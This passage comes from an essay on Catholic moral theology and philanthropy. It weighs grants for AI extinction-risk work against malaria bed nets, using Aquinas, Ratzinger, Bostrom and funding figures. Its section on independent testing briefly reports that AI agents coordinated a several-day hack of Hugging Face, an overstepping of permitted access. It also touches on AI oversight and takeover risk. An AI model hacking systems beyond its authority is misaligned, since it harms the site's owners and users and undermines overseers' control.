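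Riedener says early in the paper that he is mostly asking what humanity ought to do, not what any individual ought to do. He later infers that Christians have strong reasons to donate money to work against extinction. That inference needs an account of how a duty of the whole species divides among its members, and he doesn't give one. Aquinas's own example suggests that such a duty need not divide equally, since the multitude's duty to have children leaves monks and nuns free not to have any.

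A foundation that holds shares in a company building dangerous AI profits from the danger and has some say over it, perhaps without realizing it. The same is true of a diocese whose pension fund holds such shares. The strict duty plausibly applies to both. Voting the shares for more caution, or selling them, would take little or nothing from the poor.

The council faced a similar question about nuclear weapons. In *Gaudium et spes* (in the Holy See's English translation), the bishops feared that humanity might come to know only "the dreadful peace of death". They asked government officials and military leaders especially to think constantly about their responsibility before God and the human race. They also told everyone else not to leave the work of peace to a few, because officials depend on public opinion. They called the arms race a trap for humanity that "ensnares the poor to an intolerable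 degree", since governments were spending extravagantly on weapons while so much misery went unrelieved.

Disarmament would have reduced the danger and freed money for the poor at the same time. Similarly, if the people building dangerous AI stopped, protecting humanity would not need to take anything from the hungry. The two goals compete mainly when donors have to pay for protection because the builders won't stop. The council did not rank the two in its passage on investment either. It asked planners for "a right balance" between present needs and those of the next generation, and told them always to keep in mind the urgent needs of poor countries.

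### How small a risk does the duty cover?

A ban on causing extinction clearly applies to an act that would certainly cause it, but almost any act carries some chance of doing so. A couple who have a baby run a minute risk that the child will grow up to release a plague that kills everyone. If the ban covered every such risk, it would forbid almost everything people do.

According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, the physicist Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project, would have stopped it if calculations had put the chance of destroying the earth above about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. His limit may seem far too high, but he needed a figure, and a bare rule of "never" doesn't supply one.

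Riedener deals with the problem in a footnote. Aquinas thought that an unforeseen consequence affects the goodness of an act only if it usually follows from acts of that kind. Riedener says this can't be right, because someone who throws stones off a cliff acts wrongly even if the stones kill a passerby only 5 percent of the time. He suggests restating the doctrine of double effect in terms of expected value, or something like it. That is sensible, but it brings back the weighing he had excluded. An AI company then breaks its duty if the expected harm is out of proportion to the expected good, so applying the doctrine requires estimating both.

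The companies would still face a severe test. If a new model adds a one-in-1,000 chance of extinction, that amounts to eight million expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive, without counting possible people or appealing to the image of God. It is hard to imagine a benefit proportionate to that, especially if the company could make the model safer by waiting.

The trustees' position is different, because they would only be slightly reducing a risk that others create. For a one-in-ten-billion reduction to match the nets, extinction would have to be as bad as 20 trillion deaths, or 2,500 times as bad as the death of everyone now alive. A longtermist can easily reach that figure by counting possible lives. A Thomist who doesn't count them would have to say how much worse it is for the image of God to vanish from the earth than for eight billion people to die, and nobody knows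 how to put a number on that. If the loss is infinite, any chance of preventing it outweighs the nets, hospitals, schools and every other use of money.

If the loss is finite, the result depends on how much the AI group reduces the risk of extinction. At the rate Greaves and MacAskill assume, $10 million lowers the risk by one in ten million. For the grant to outweigh helping the poor, extinction then needs to be only two and a half times as bad as the death of everyone alive, and a Thomist could readily believe that it is. Riedener's three reasons might therefore favor an unusually effective AI grant. But this would mean weighing them alongside the needs of the poor, which he wanted to avoid.

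### Hope without utopia

Piotr Wygnanski, the Durham priest who has also made a scriptural case for protecting humanity's future, starts from love instead of duty. In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future* (2024), he thinks that secular arguments rarely move people to sacrifice for distant generations, because nobody can meet them. He looks for a stronger motive in Joseph Ratzinger's theology, mostly in works from before Ratzinger became Benedict XVI.

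Ratzinger distrusted any hope of perfecting the world through planning. He compared the promised future to the fruit that hung just out of Tantalus's reach in Greek myth, because it always belongs to some later generation and people use up the present for its sake. He repeated this complaint as pope. He thought hope in God was different because eternity can enter the present in a way that the future cannot. In his view, Christians who have this hope belong to one body with everyone who has lived or will live, so they can love people they will never meet and expect nothing in return. He also held that the dead remain bound to the living, and asked how anyone could be at peace while others still suffer on their account.

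The founder of an AI company could usefully consider that last question, and so could a trustee who chose not to fund the nets. But Wygnanski says he is writing about motives, not moral standards, so he doesn't tell the trustees which grant to prefer. Ratzinger does narrow the reasons they could give. He thought the kind of hope placed in a civilization that fills the galaxy with happy people was empty, but he explicitly called it a responsibility to shield descendants from a danger we have created.

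Not every Christian ethicist agrees that love of neighbor extends to people in the far future. According to Roser and colleagues' summary of his chapter in their book, Synowiec defines neighbors as people we can personally affect. That includes everyone alive today but not people in the far future, because we have neither the knowledge nor the power to treat them as neighbors. He may be right that we lack the knowledge, but it is harder to deny that we have the power if people now alive can decide whether anyone will live in the far future.

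### Would God let humanity die out?

In an earlier article, *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future*, Wygnanski compares humanity to a young person who could squander a vocation. A former Catholic objected in the comments that this contradicts the creed, which says Christ will return to judge the living and the dead. The commenter reasoned that some people must still be alive then, so humanity can't go extinct first. Wygnanski argues in the article that Christians have no grounds for treating Christ's return as a safety net against man-made catastrophes. He points out that early Christians such as Tertullian prayed for the end to be delayed, which makes sense only if human conduct can affect when it comes. Riedener answers more bluntly that believers still have to check their brakes, meaning that faith doesn't excuse them from taking precautions. His co-editor Dominic Roser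 apparently thinks it may justify taking slightly fewer.

Roser has since written *All the Lives You Can Change* (2026), a guide to effective altruism for Christians, with David Zhang and J. D. Bauman. In *Announcing All the Lives You Can Change*, Bauman describes effective altruism as a tool that is often necessary for loving one's neighbor in a globalized world. The book recommends working against both extinction and poverty. The three writers suggest that even if God will not let humanity die out, he may save it through people's efforts, much as he used Mary's obedience and Judas's treachery. They also cite the theologian N. T. Wright, who thinks that God's new creation will fulfil human efforts to build a better world rather than replace them.

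*Christians and effective altruism*, a review on the blog Thing of Things, quotes these passages. The reviewer, who is at most "dubiously" a Christian, finds them unconvincing and suspects that the conclusion came before the arguments. The reviewer argues that malaria has no place in the new creation either, so Wright's view gives no reason to prefer AI-risk work to bed nets. If God will certainly preserve humanity, efforts to prevent extinction don't affect whether it survives. And if Christians should make such efforts anyway, in case God wants to use them, they could defend any other ineffective work the same way.

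The reviewer is right that the two grants differ. Many Christians believe God has promised that humanity will last until Christ returns, but nobody believes he has promised that a particular child won't die of malaria. But a trustee who goes by expected value and is 99 percent sure of the first promise would still value the AI grant at 50 times the nets. Certainty would remove the case for preventing extinction, though the promise doesn't rule out a catastrophe that kills most people.

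The reviewer thinks Christian longtermists should have priorities of their own. They might try to stop bad values from becoming permanent, keep people from gradually losing power to AI, preserve the Church, or save money to give away centuries from now. The first two fit the option for the poor well, for the same reason that work against a permanent tyranny does. Saving money for centuries fits it badly because, as Francis said, today's poor cannot keep waiting.

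The review also describes a friend who is a serious Christian and effective altruist. She thinks healing the schism between the Catholic and Orthodox churches may be one of the most important causes in the world. She gives her money to the Against Malaria Foundation because she opposes abortion and believes bednets are the cheapest way to prevent miscarriages.

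## Can AI-risk work be justified by what it does for people who are poor now?

A trustee who counts only people already alive can still worry about AI, because a catastrophe would kill them too, including the villagers who need nets. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If the AI group's $10 million lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten billion, as the running example assumes, it saves an expected 0.8 lives, compared with 2,000 for the nets. To match the nets, the grant would have to lower the risk by about one in four million, roughly 2,400 times the assumed reduction.

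Leaving out possible people can therefore change the decision as well as the reason for it. Counting 10<sup>17</sup> possible people, the AI grant beats the nets if it lowers the risk by more than one in 50 trillion. If the true reduction lies between one in 50 trillion and one in four million, a longtermist should fund the AI group, and a trustee who counts only the living should buy nets. The choice of whom to count also affects how much the whole field should receive. The best projects usually get money first, so each further $10 million tends to achieve less. A longtermist would keep giving until the next grant lowered the risk by only one in 50 trillion, whereas the other trustee would stop at one in four million and spend the rest on nets.

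More careful assumptions raise the bar somewhat. Coefficient Giving (2026), which funds both AI safety and global health, announced in August that it and GiveWell would spend $276 million on nets for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell expects these to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100, which is cheaper than the example assumes. Nets also mostly save small children, who may live another 60 years, while Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average remaining life of people now alive at about 40 years. An AI catastrophe might also kill only half of humanity.

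Giving priority to the poor further raises the standard that AI-risk work must meet. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. The table assumes that everyone the nets save is one of these people, and changes one assumption at a time.

| What the trustees count | Cut in risk that $10 million must achieve to match the nets |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive, nets at $5,000 a life | 1 in 4.1 million |
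| Nets at $4,100 a life | 1 in 3.4 million |
| Years of life instead of lives | 1 in 2.7 million |
| A catastrophe that kills half of humanity | 1 in 2 million |
| Each life in extreme poverty counts ten times | 1 in 770,000 |
| Only lives in extreme poverty count | 1 in 400,000 |

Giving extra weight to the poor, however much, cannot raise the bar above one in 400,000, because about a tenth of the people AI endangers are extremely poor themselves. Strict priority for the poor rules out the AI grant when nearly all its benefits go to possible people, but permits it here if the AI group is effective enough. The danger from AI also makes the nets slightly less valuable, since a child saved from malaria might die in the catastrophe, but a 10 percent chance of extinction reduces their value by at most a tenth.

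### Could $10 million lower the risk that much?

By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $10 million AI grant lowers the risk by one in ten million and saves about 820 living people in expectation, fewer than half as many as the nets. So their case for the grant depends entirely on people who may never exist.

Those figures are based on a cautious 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe. If the risk is 1 percent and nothing else changes, the grant saves 8,200 living people, four times as many as the nets. But only about 800 of those are extremely poor, so a trustee who counts only the poorest would still buy nets. In this range, where the money goes depends on whether the trustee applies the option for the poor. If the risk is 10 percent, as some insiders now think, the grant saves 82,000 people, about 8,000 of them extremely poor, and does better than the nets by either measure.

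All of this assumes that $1 billion prevents one catastrophe in a hundred, which nobody has measured. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes a recent $10 million grant, the same size as the trustees', to help the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In a few years, anyone will be able to check how many mathematicians came and what they proved, but not whether the risk of extinction fell by one in four million.

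Older grants are not much easier to judge. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls giving $250,000 in 2019 to a student project that grew into MATS, a training program for AI-safety researchers. MATS now runs several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people, and reports that more than 80 percent of its alumni work full time in the field. That is an excellent training record, but how much the alumni have improved other people's safety depends on whether companies and governments act on their work.

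Trustees can at least ask whether the required result is absurd. A hundred grants of $10 million come to $1 billion, about what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. If each grant just matched the nets, the hundred would together lower the risk by one in 41,000. If the danger is 10 percent, they would have to prevent about one catastrophe in 4,100, which doesn't seem too much to expect of a year's work. If the danger is only 0.1 percent, they would have to prevent one in 41, which does seem too much.

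That is an average, and the next grant may achieve less. Coefficient's main constraint is now staff time. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post that encourages people to apply for grantmaking jobs, millions of dollars can go unspent for another year because nobody has time to investigate where to give them. A trustee who gives $10 million to a large AI-safety fund might mostly add to the money waiting to be spent. One who finds a good group that the large funders have missed could do much better, but finding one takes expertise that a Catholic foundation probably lacks.

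The grant could also do harm. Bostrom lists ways a campaign to pause AI could backfire, such as coming too early and discrediting later warnings, or shifting AI development to the military. If a campaign has a 50 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 45 percent chance of raising it by the same amount, then on average it lowers the risk by one in 20 million, which saves about 400 lives in expectation. But advocacy can succeed on a scale that a single research project rarely can. If $10 million had even a one-in-1,000 chance of producing laws that lowered the risk by one in 1,000, it would save 8,200 lives in expectation.

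The Stanford economist Jones (2025) argues in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* that governments have good reason to pay for AI safety even if they ignore future generations. He notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of its national income during the Covid pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country produces per person in a year. In most of the scenarios he models, the danger from AI justifies spending at least 1 percent of national income a year, although the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

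Jones's standard is far easier to meet than the trustees'. At $10 million a life, a $10 million grant needs to save only one American in expectation, which means cutting the risk by about one in 340 million. Trustees who could buy nets instead need a cut about 80 times as large. Jones's argument therefore gives the US Treasury a strong reason to spend on AI safety, because it would otherwise pay American prices to save lives. It gives the foundation a much weaker reason, except perhaps to fund advocacy aimed at the Treasury.

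Trustees who follow Curran and compare claims one at a time would buy the nets even if the two grants did equal good in total. It would be wrong to refuse a one-in-four-million risk of death to spare a stranger a one-in-2,000 risk, so by Curran's test living people's claims on the AI grant are too small to compete with a villager's claim to a net. Their claims would be large enough only if a program made a serious difference to each person's chances of survival, and governments are much more likely than foundations to run such a program.

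### Would poor people gain if AI came sooner?

AI-risk work can harm poor people if it delays medicine or growth that would have helped them. Bostrom makes this argument in his 2026 paper. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including aging. He compares building one to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die soon.

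In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, because medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. If better medicine added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33 percent.

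His more elaborate models allow safety to improve with time. In most of them, the best choice is to wait months or a few years, often by advancing quickly to AI that is ready for use and then pausing briefly, because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can test the actual system. His 2003 calculation could justify a delay of millions of years, but it counted possible people, whom the new paper sets aside. Leaving them out affects what AI-risk work should aim for, since a brief, well-timed pause and fast safety research look much better for the living than a century-long moratorium.

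Bostrom thinks priority for the worse off shortens the best delay further, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may die while they wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says people in rich countries still have more years left on average, though the gap is smaller than the gap in life expectancy at birth. He also considers the view that a life is complete at about seventy. This would favor a longer delay, since a reckless launch could kill children who would otherwise have reached seventy. He rejects this view because old people might well want more years if they were healthy. A trustee can accept his reason and still think that a child who may die at three has a stronger claim than a healthy man of eighty who wants another thousand years.

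Much depends on who would get the medicine, a question Bostrom leaves aside. Suppose a villager has a 1 percent chance of receiving it and would otherwise live another 40 years. On his figures, an immediate launch raises her life expectancy only if the risk of extinction is below about 25 percent. If her chance is one in a thousand, the limit falls to about 3 percent. She has some reason to be pessimistic. Effective combination treatment for HIV arrived in 1996, but by the end of 2003 it had reached only about 2 percent of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it. Nets cost about $5 each, yet 10 of the Congo's 26 provinces would have had no funding for their next campaign without the August grant.

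Averages can hide this problem. A plan that killed 97 percent of humanity and gave the other 3 percent 1,400 years each would also pass Bostrom's simple test, since it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would reject it, and the option for the poor gives a further reason to reject it, because the survivors would probably be rich. Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* treats concern for living people as one component of a more plausible ethical view, which is a fairer use of the result.

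Other economic models justify far less risk. In the main scenario of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year, and society should still go ahead only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. This is probably so far below Bostrom's 97 percent because extra income matters less to people who already have plenty, while Bostrom's patients gain centuries of life. But extra income matters a great deal to someone living on $3 a day. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described a dream scenario in which poor countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year. After ten years, a person on $3 a day would have more than $18 a day. Amodei was less confident about growth and inequality than about AI's ability to invent new technologies.

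Häggström, who is 58, has less to gain from waiting than a young man does, but he opposes rushing AI development and worries that AI may kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead* he attacks Bostrom's paper and a recent one by Amodei as arguments for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

Poor people could also lose from AI without any catastrophe. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60 percent of jobs in rich countries and 26 percent in low-income ones. Workers in low-income countries are therefore less exposed for now, but fewer of them are in a position to benefit. The United Nations Development Programme warned in December 2025 that AI may widen the gap between countries. If machines take over call-center and data work, poor countries would lose one of the ways other countries have grown richer.

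Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) acknowledges that AI could cause instability for many workers. Subject to shareholder approval, the company is committing 5 percent of its shares to a fund that might make large donations or pay particular groups of people directly. This could help a great many people, but a Kenyan who loses her job to AI would depend on the generosity of a company on another continent that wholly owns the fund. That is a milder version of the concentrated power that worries Leo.

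The poor have an interest in both the speed and the safety of AI development. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it much is good for them on nearly any assumption. A long moratorium is harder to justify to a woman with tuberculosis, unless the danger from AI is high or she has little hope of getting a cure that AI helps develop.

### Which AI-risk work fits what Leo asks for?

In paragraphs 106 to 110 of *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo calls for prudence, rigorous evaluation and at times a slower pace of adoption. He also wants human oversight of AI systems and shared control over the technology. He makes these requests for the sake of people AI already affects, so a trustee can act on the requests without any view about the distant future.

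Independent testing meets them best. Coefficient recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's AI agents had coordinated a several-day hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Coefficient also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which publishes data on how fast AI is advancing. Both groups help outsiders judge what AI companies are doing. Neither exists to help the poor, but a health ministry in a poor country deciding whether to adopt an AI system needs such information at least as much as one in a rich country, because it has fewer experts of its own.

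Research on making AI obey its operators is harder to assess. It reduces the chance that AI will act against everyone's wishes, which also reduces the danger to the poor. But a perfectly obedient AI would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, so this research does more to meet Leo's request for safety than his request for shared control. The trustees could favor groups that publish their methods, or fund work on who should be allowed to give such systems orders.

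Laws that let governments delay dangerous models fit Leo's call for a slower pace, provided they also allow safe ones to be released. Bostrom fears that enforcing a pause might require strong controls and move the world toward totalitarianism. A worldwide ban that two or three governments policed in secret might lower the risk of extinction but leave the poor with no say. An agreement that gave poor countries seats on the inspecting body would take longer to negotiate but would be much closer to what Leo wants.

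Some work protects the poor whether or not the worst fears about AI are justified. AI might help terrorists make a new disease, so Coefficient also funds protective masks, better detection of pathogens and faster development of treatments. A clinic in the Congo could use all of these against the next outbreak of Ebola. If the trustees want the AI-risk work that helps living poor people most per dollar, this kind of work is a sensible place to look first.

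Oversight also requires some independence from the people under scrutiny, but much of the money for AI safety comes, or will soon come, from AI wealth. TNW, a technology news site, points out that independent scrutiny of the leading companies is coming to depend on their share prices. According to Manifund, a funding platform, Coefficient has arranged to give certain investment stakes to the Against Malaria Foundation so that Coefficient itself has no financial interest in companies that its AI-policy grants might affect. Even with a small grant, a Catholic foundation with no AI shares could offer a kind of independence that richer donors can't easily supply.

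### Has money for AI safety come at the expense of global health?

Coefficient is the largest funder of AI safety. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, an online survey of the field, reports that Longview Philanthropy already seems to have tripled its giving this year, and that Macroscopic Ventures is more than tripling its own, to about $100 million.

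Giving to global health has grown at the same time, partly from the same source. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million that year to programs that it expects to save about 86,000 lives. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced an increase in its 2026 contribution from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient, the largest donor to AI safety, is therefore giving a similar amount to GiveWell's recommendations. Hupfer fears that longtermist reasoning will drain resources from people in need, but these figures don't show that happening.

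They also don't show that the two causes never compete. Berger wrote in March that Coefficient still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions" between its funds. If nobody there had worried about AI, the money for AI safety might have gone to health, animals or housing, or stayed in its donors' investments, and nobody can observe which it would have been. GiveWell expects that more than four million young children will go on dying each year in poorer countries, most of them from preventable causes, so health programs could use more money.

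Coefficient gives one reason to think that concern about AI has sped up its health giving. If transformative AI goes well, it may make the world so much richer that poor countries need less help from donors, so money for health programs would do more good now than later. The same is true if AI goes badly and causes extinction, because money saved for later would then help no one. A trustee who expects enormous changes soon therefore has more reason to spend on the poor today, even before deciding how much to give to AI safety.

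The increase may not last. Coefficient calls it a one-off surge and bases it partly on volatile assets. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) says the organization wants the field to depend less on any single funder, itself included. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for philanthropy, which could pay out $37 billion a year. Anthropic's seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Many of the company's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, which favors both AI safety and global health, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). But if AI shares collapse, health charities and safety groups could lose funding at the same time.

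Laws that slow AI down might lower those share prices and leave less money for nets. The trustees shouldn't give this possibility much weight, because the same argument would excuse almost any harm a generous company did to the poor while making its money.

The trustees should think more about how other donors will respond to their grant. GiveWell (2021) estimated that $4,500 spent on nets in Guinea would save 1.3 lives directly, but only 1.0 after allowing for other funders who would shift money from nets to other programs. Donors to AI safety affect one another in the same way. If Coefficient would have funded the AI group anyway, the trustees' $10 million in effect pays for whatever Coefficient funds instead, which may be nothing until its staff have time to choose.

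### A budget for a Catholic foundation

Suppose the trustees set aside $9 million for urgent needs, $900,000 for AI-risk work and $100,000 to give poor communities a say. At $5,000 a life, spending that last $1 million on nets instead would have saved 200 people. The trustees should record that number along with their reasons. To save as many living people as $900,000 spent on nets, the AI grant must lower the risk by about one in 46 million.

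A trustee who relied on a single estimate would give everything to whichever grant it favored. These trustees divide the money because they don't know whether the AI group can clear the bar, and because they have a duty to people in urgent need that a grant with no visible result may never fulfill. If they later find strong evidence that the group is unusually effective, they have good reason to give it more than $900,000. If the danger turns out to be closer to 0.1 percent than to 10 percent, they should probably give it nothing.

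Before paying, funders could ask the AI group what a government or company would do differently if the work succeeded, and who else would have funded it. They should also ask whether it would delay anything that poor people need. A project to help African health ministries test AI systems, or to pay for experts from poor countries to take part in negotiations on AI rules, would fit Leo's requests well, though it might be too small for the largest donors to notice. A group that wants to keep the most powerful AI under the control of one trusted company would find those requests harder to meet, even if its work were estimated to save more lives.

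Poor communities should have their say before the trustees settle these amounts, since Leo objects to presenting people with decisions that others have already made. Surveys are the cheapest way to begin. In 2019 the research group IDinsight, working with GiveWell, asked roughly 1,800 people in poor parts of Kenya and Ghana how they would weigh saving lives against raising incomes. Respondents put more weight on saving lives, especially those of young children, than GiveWell's staff had, and GiveWell later changed its own weights. Researchers could similarly ask people what they would give up for protection against an AI disaster. But hardly anyone has a reliable sense of a one-in-four-million chance, and answering a survey doesn't give people any power.

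Some funds go further and let the people they serve help choose grants. FRIDA, which supports young feminists, lets applicants vote on one another's proposals, and the Disability Rights Fund includes disabled activists among the people who choose its grants. The foundation could adapt this by paying a panel of thirty adults, drawn by lot from the districts where the nets would go. A lottery would make it harder for the priest, the chief and the best-educated families to fill every seat. Local health workers could explain what nets and clinics achieve, and the AI group and one of its critics could each make their case. The trustees would give the panel a range of estimates for the chance of a takeover, so its members would only have to say how much present help they'd give up for that much protection.

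The panel could then decide how to spend its districts' share of the $9 million, even if it preferred a clinic to more nets. A veto over the AI grant is harder to defend, because that grant also protects people who have no seat on the panel. But if most members opposed it, the trustees should have to respond to their objections in writing and meet them again before paying. The trustees could also approve the AI grant for only a year at a time, since the evidence about AI changes quickly and no village will depend on the money. The commitment to the villages should run for at least three years, the life of a net, and the trustees should give the villages notice before it ends.
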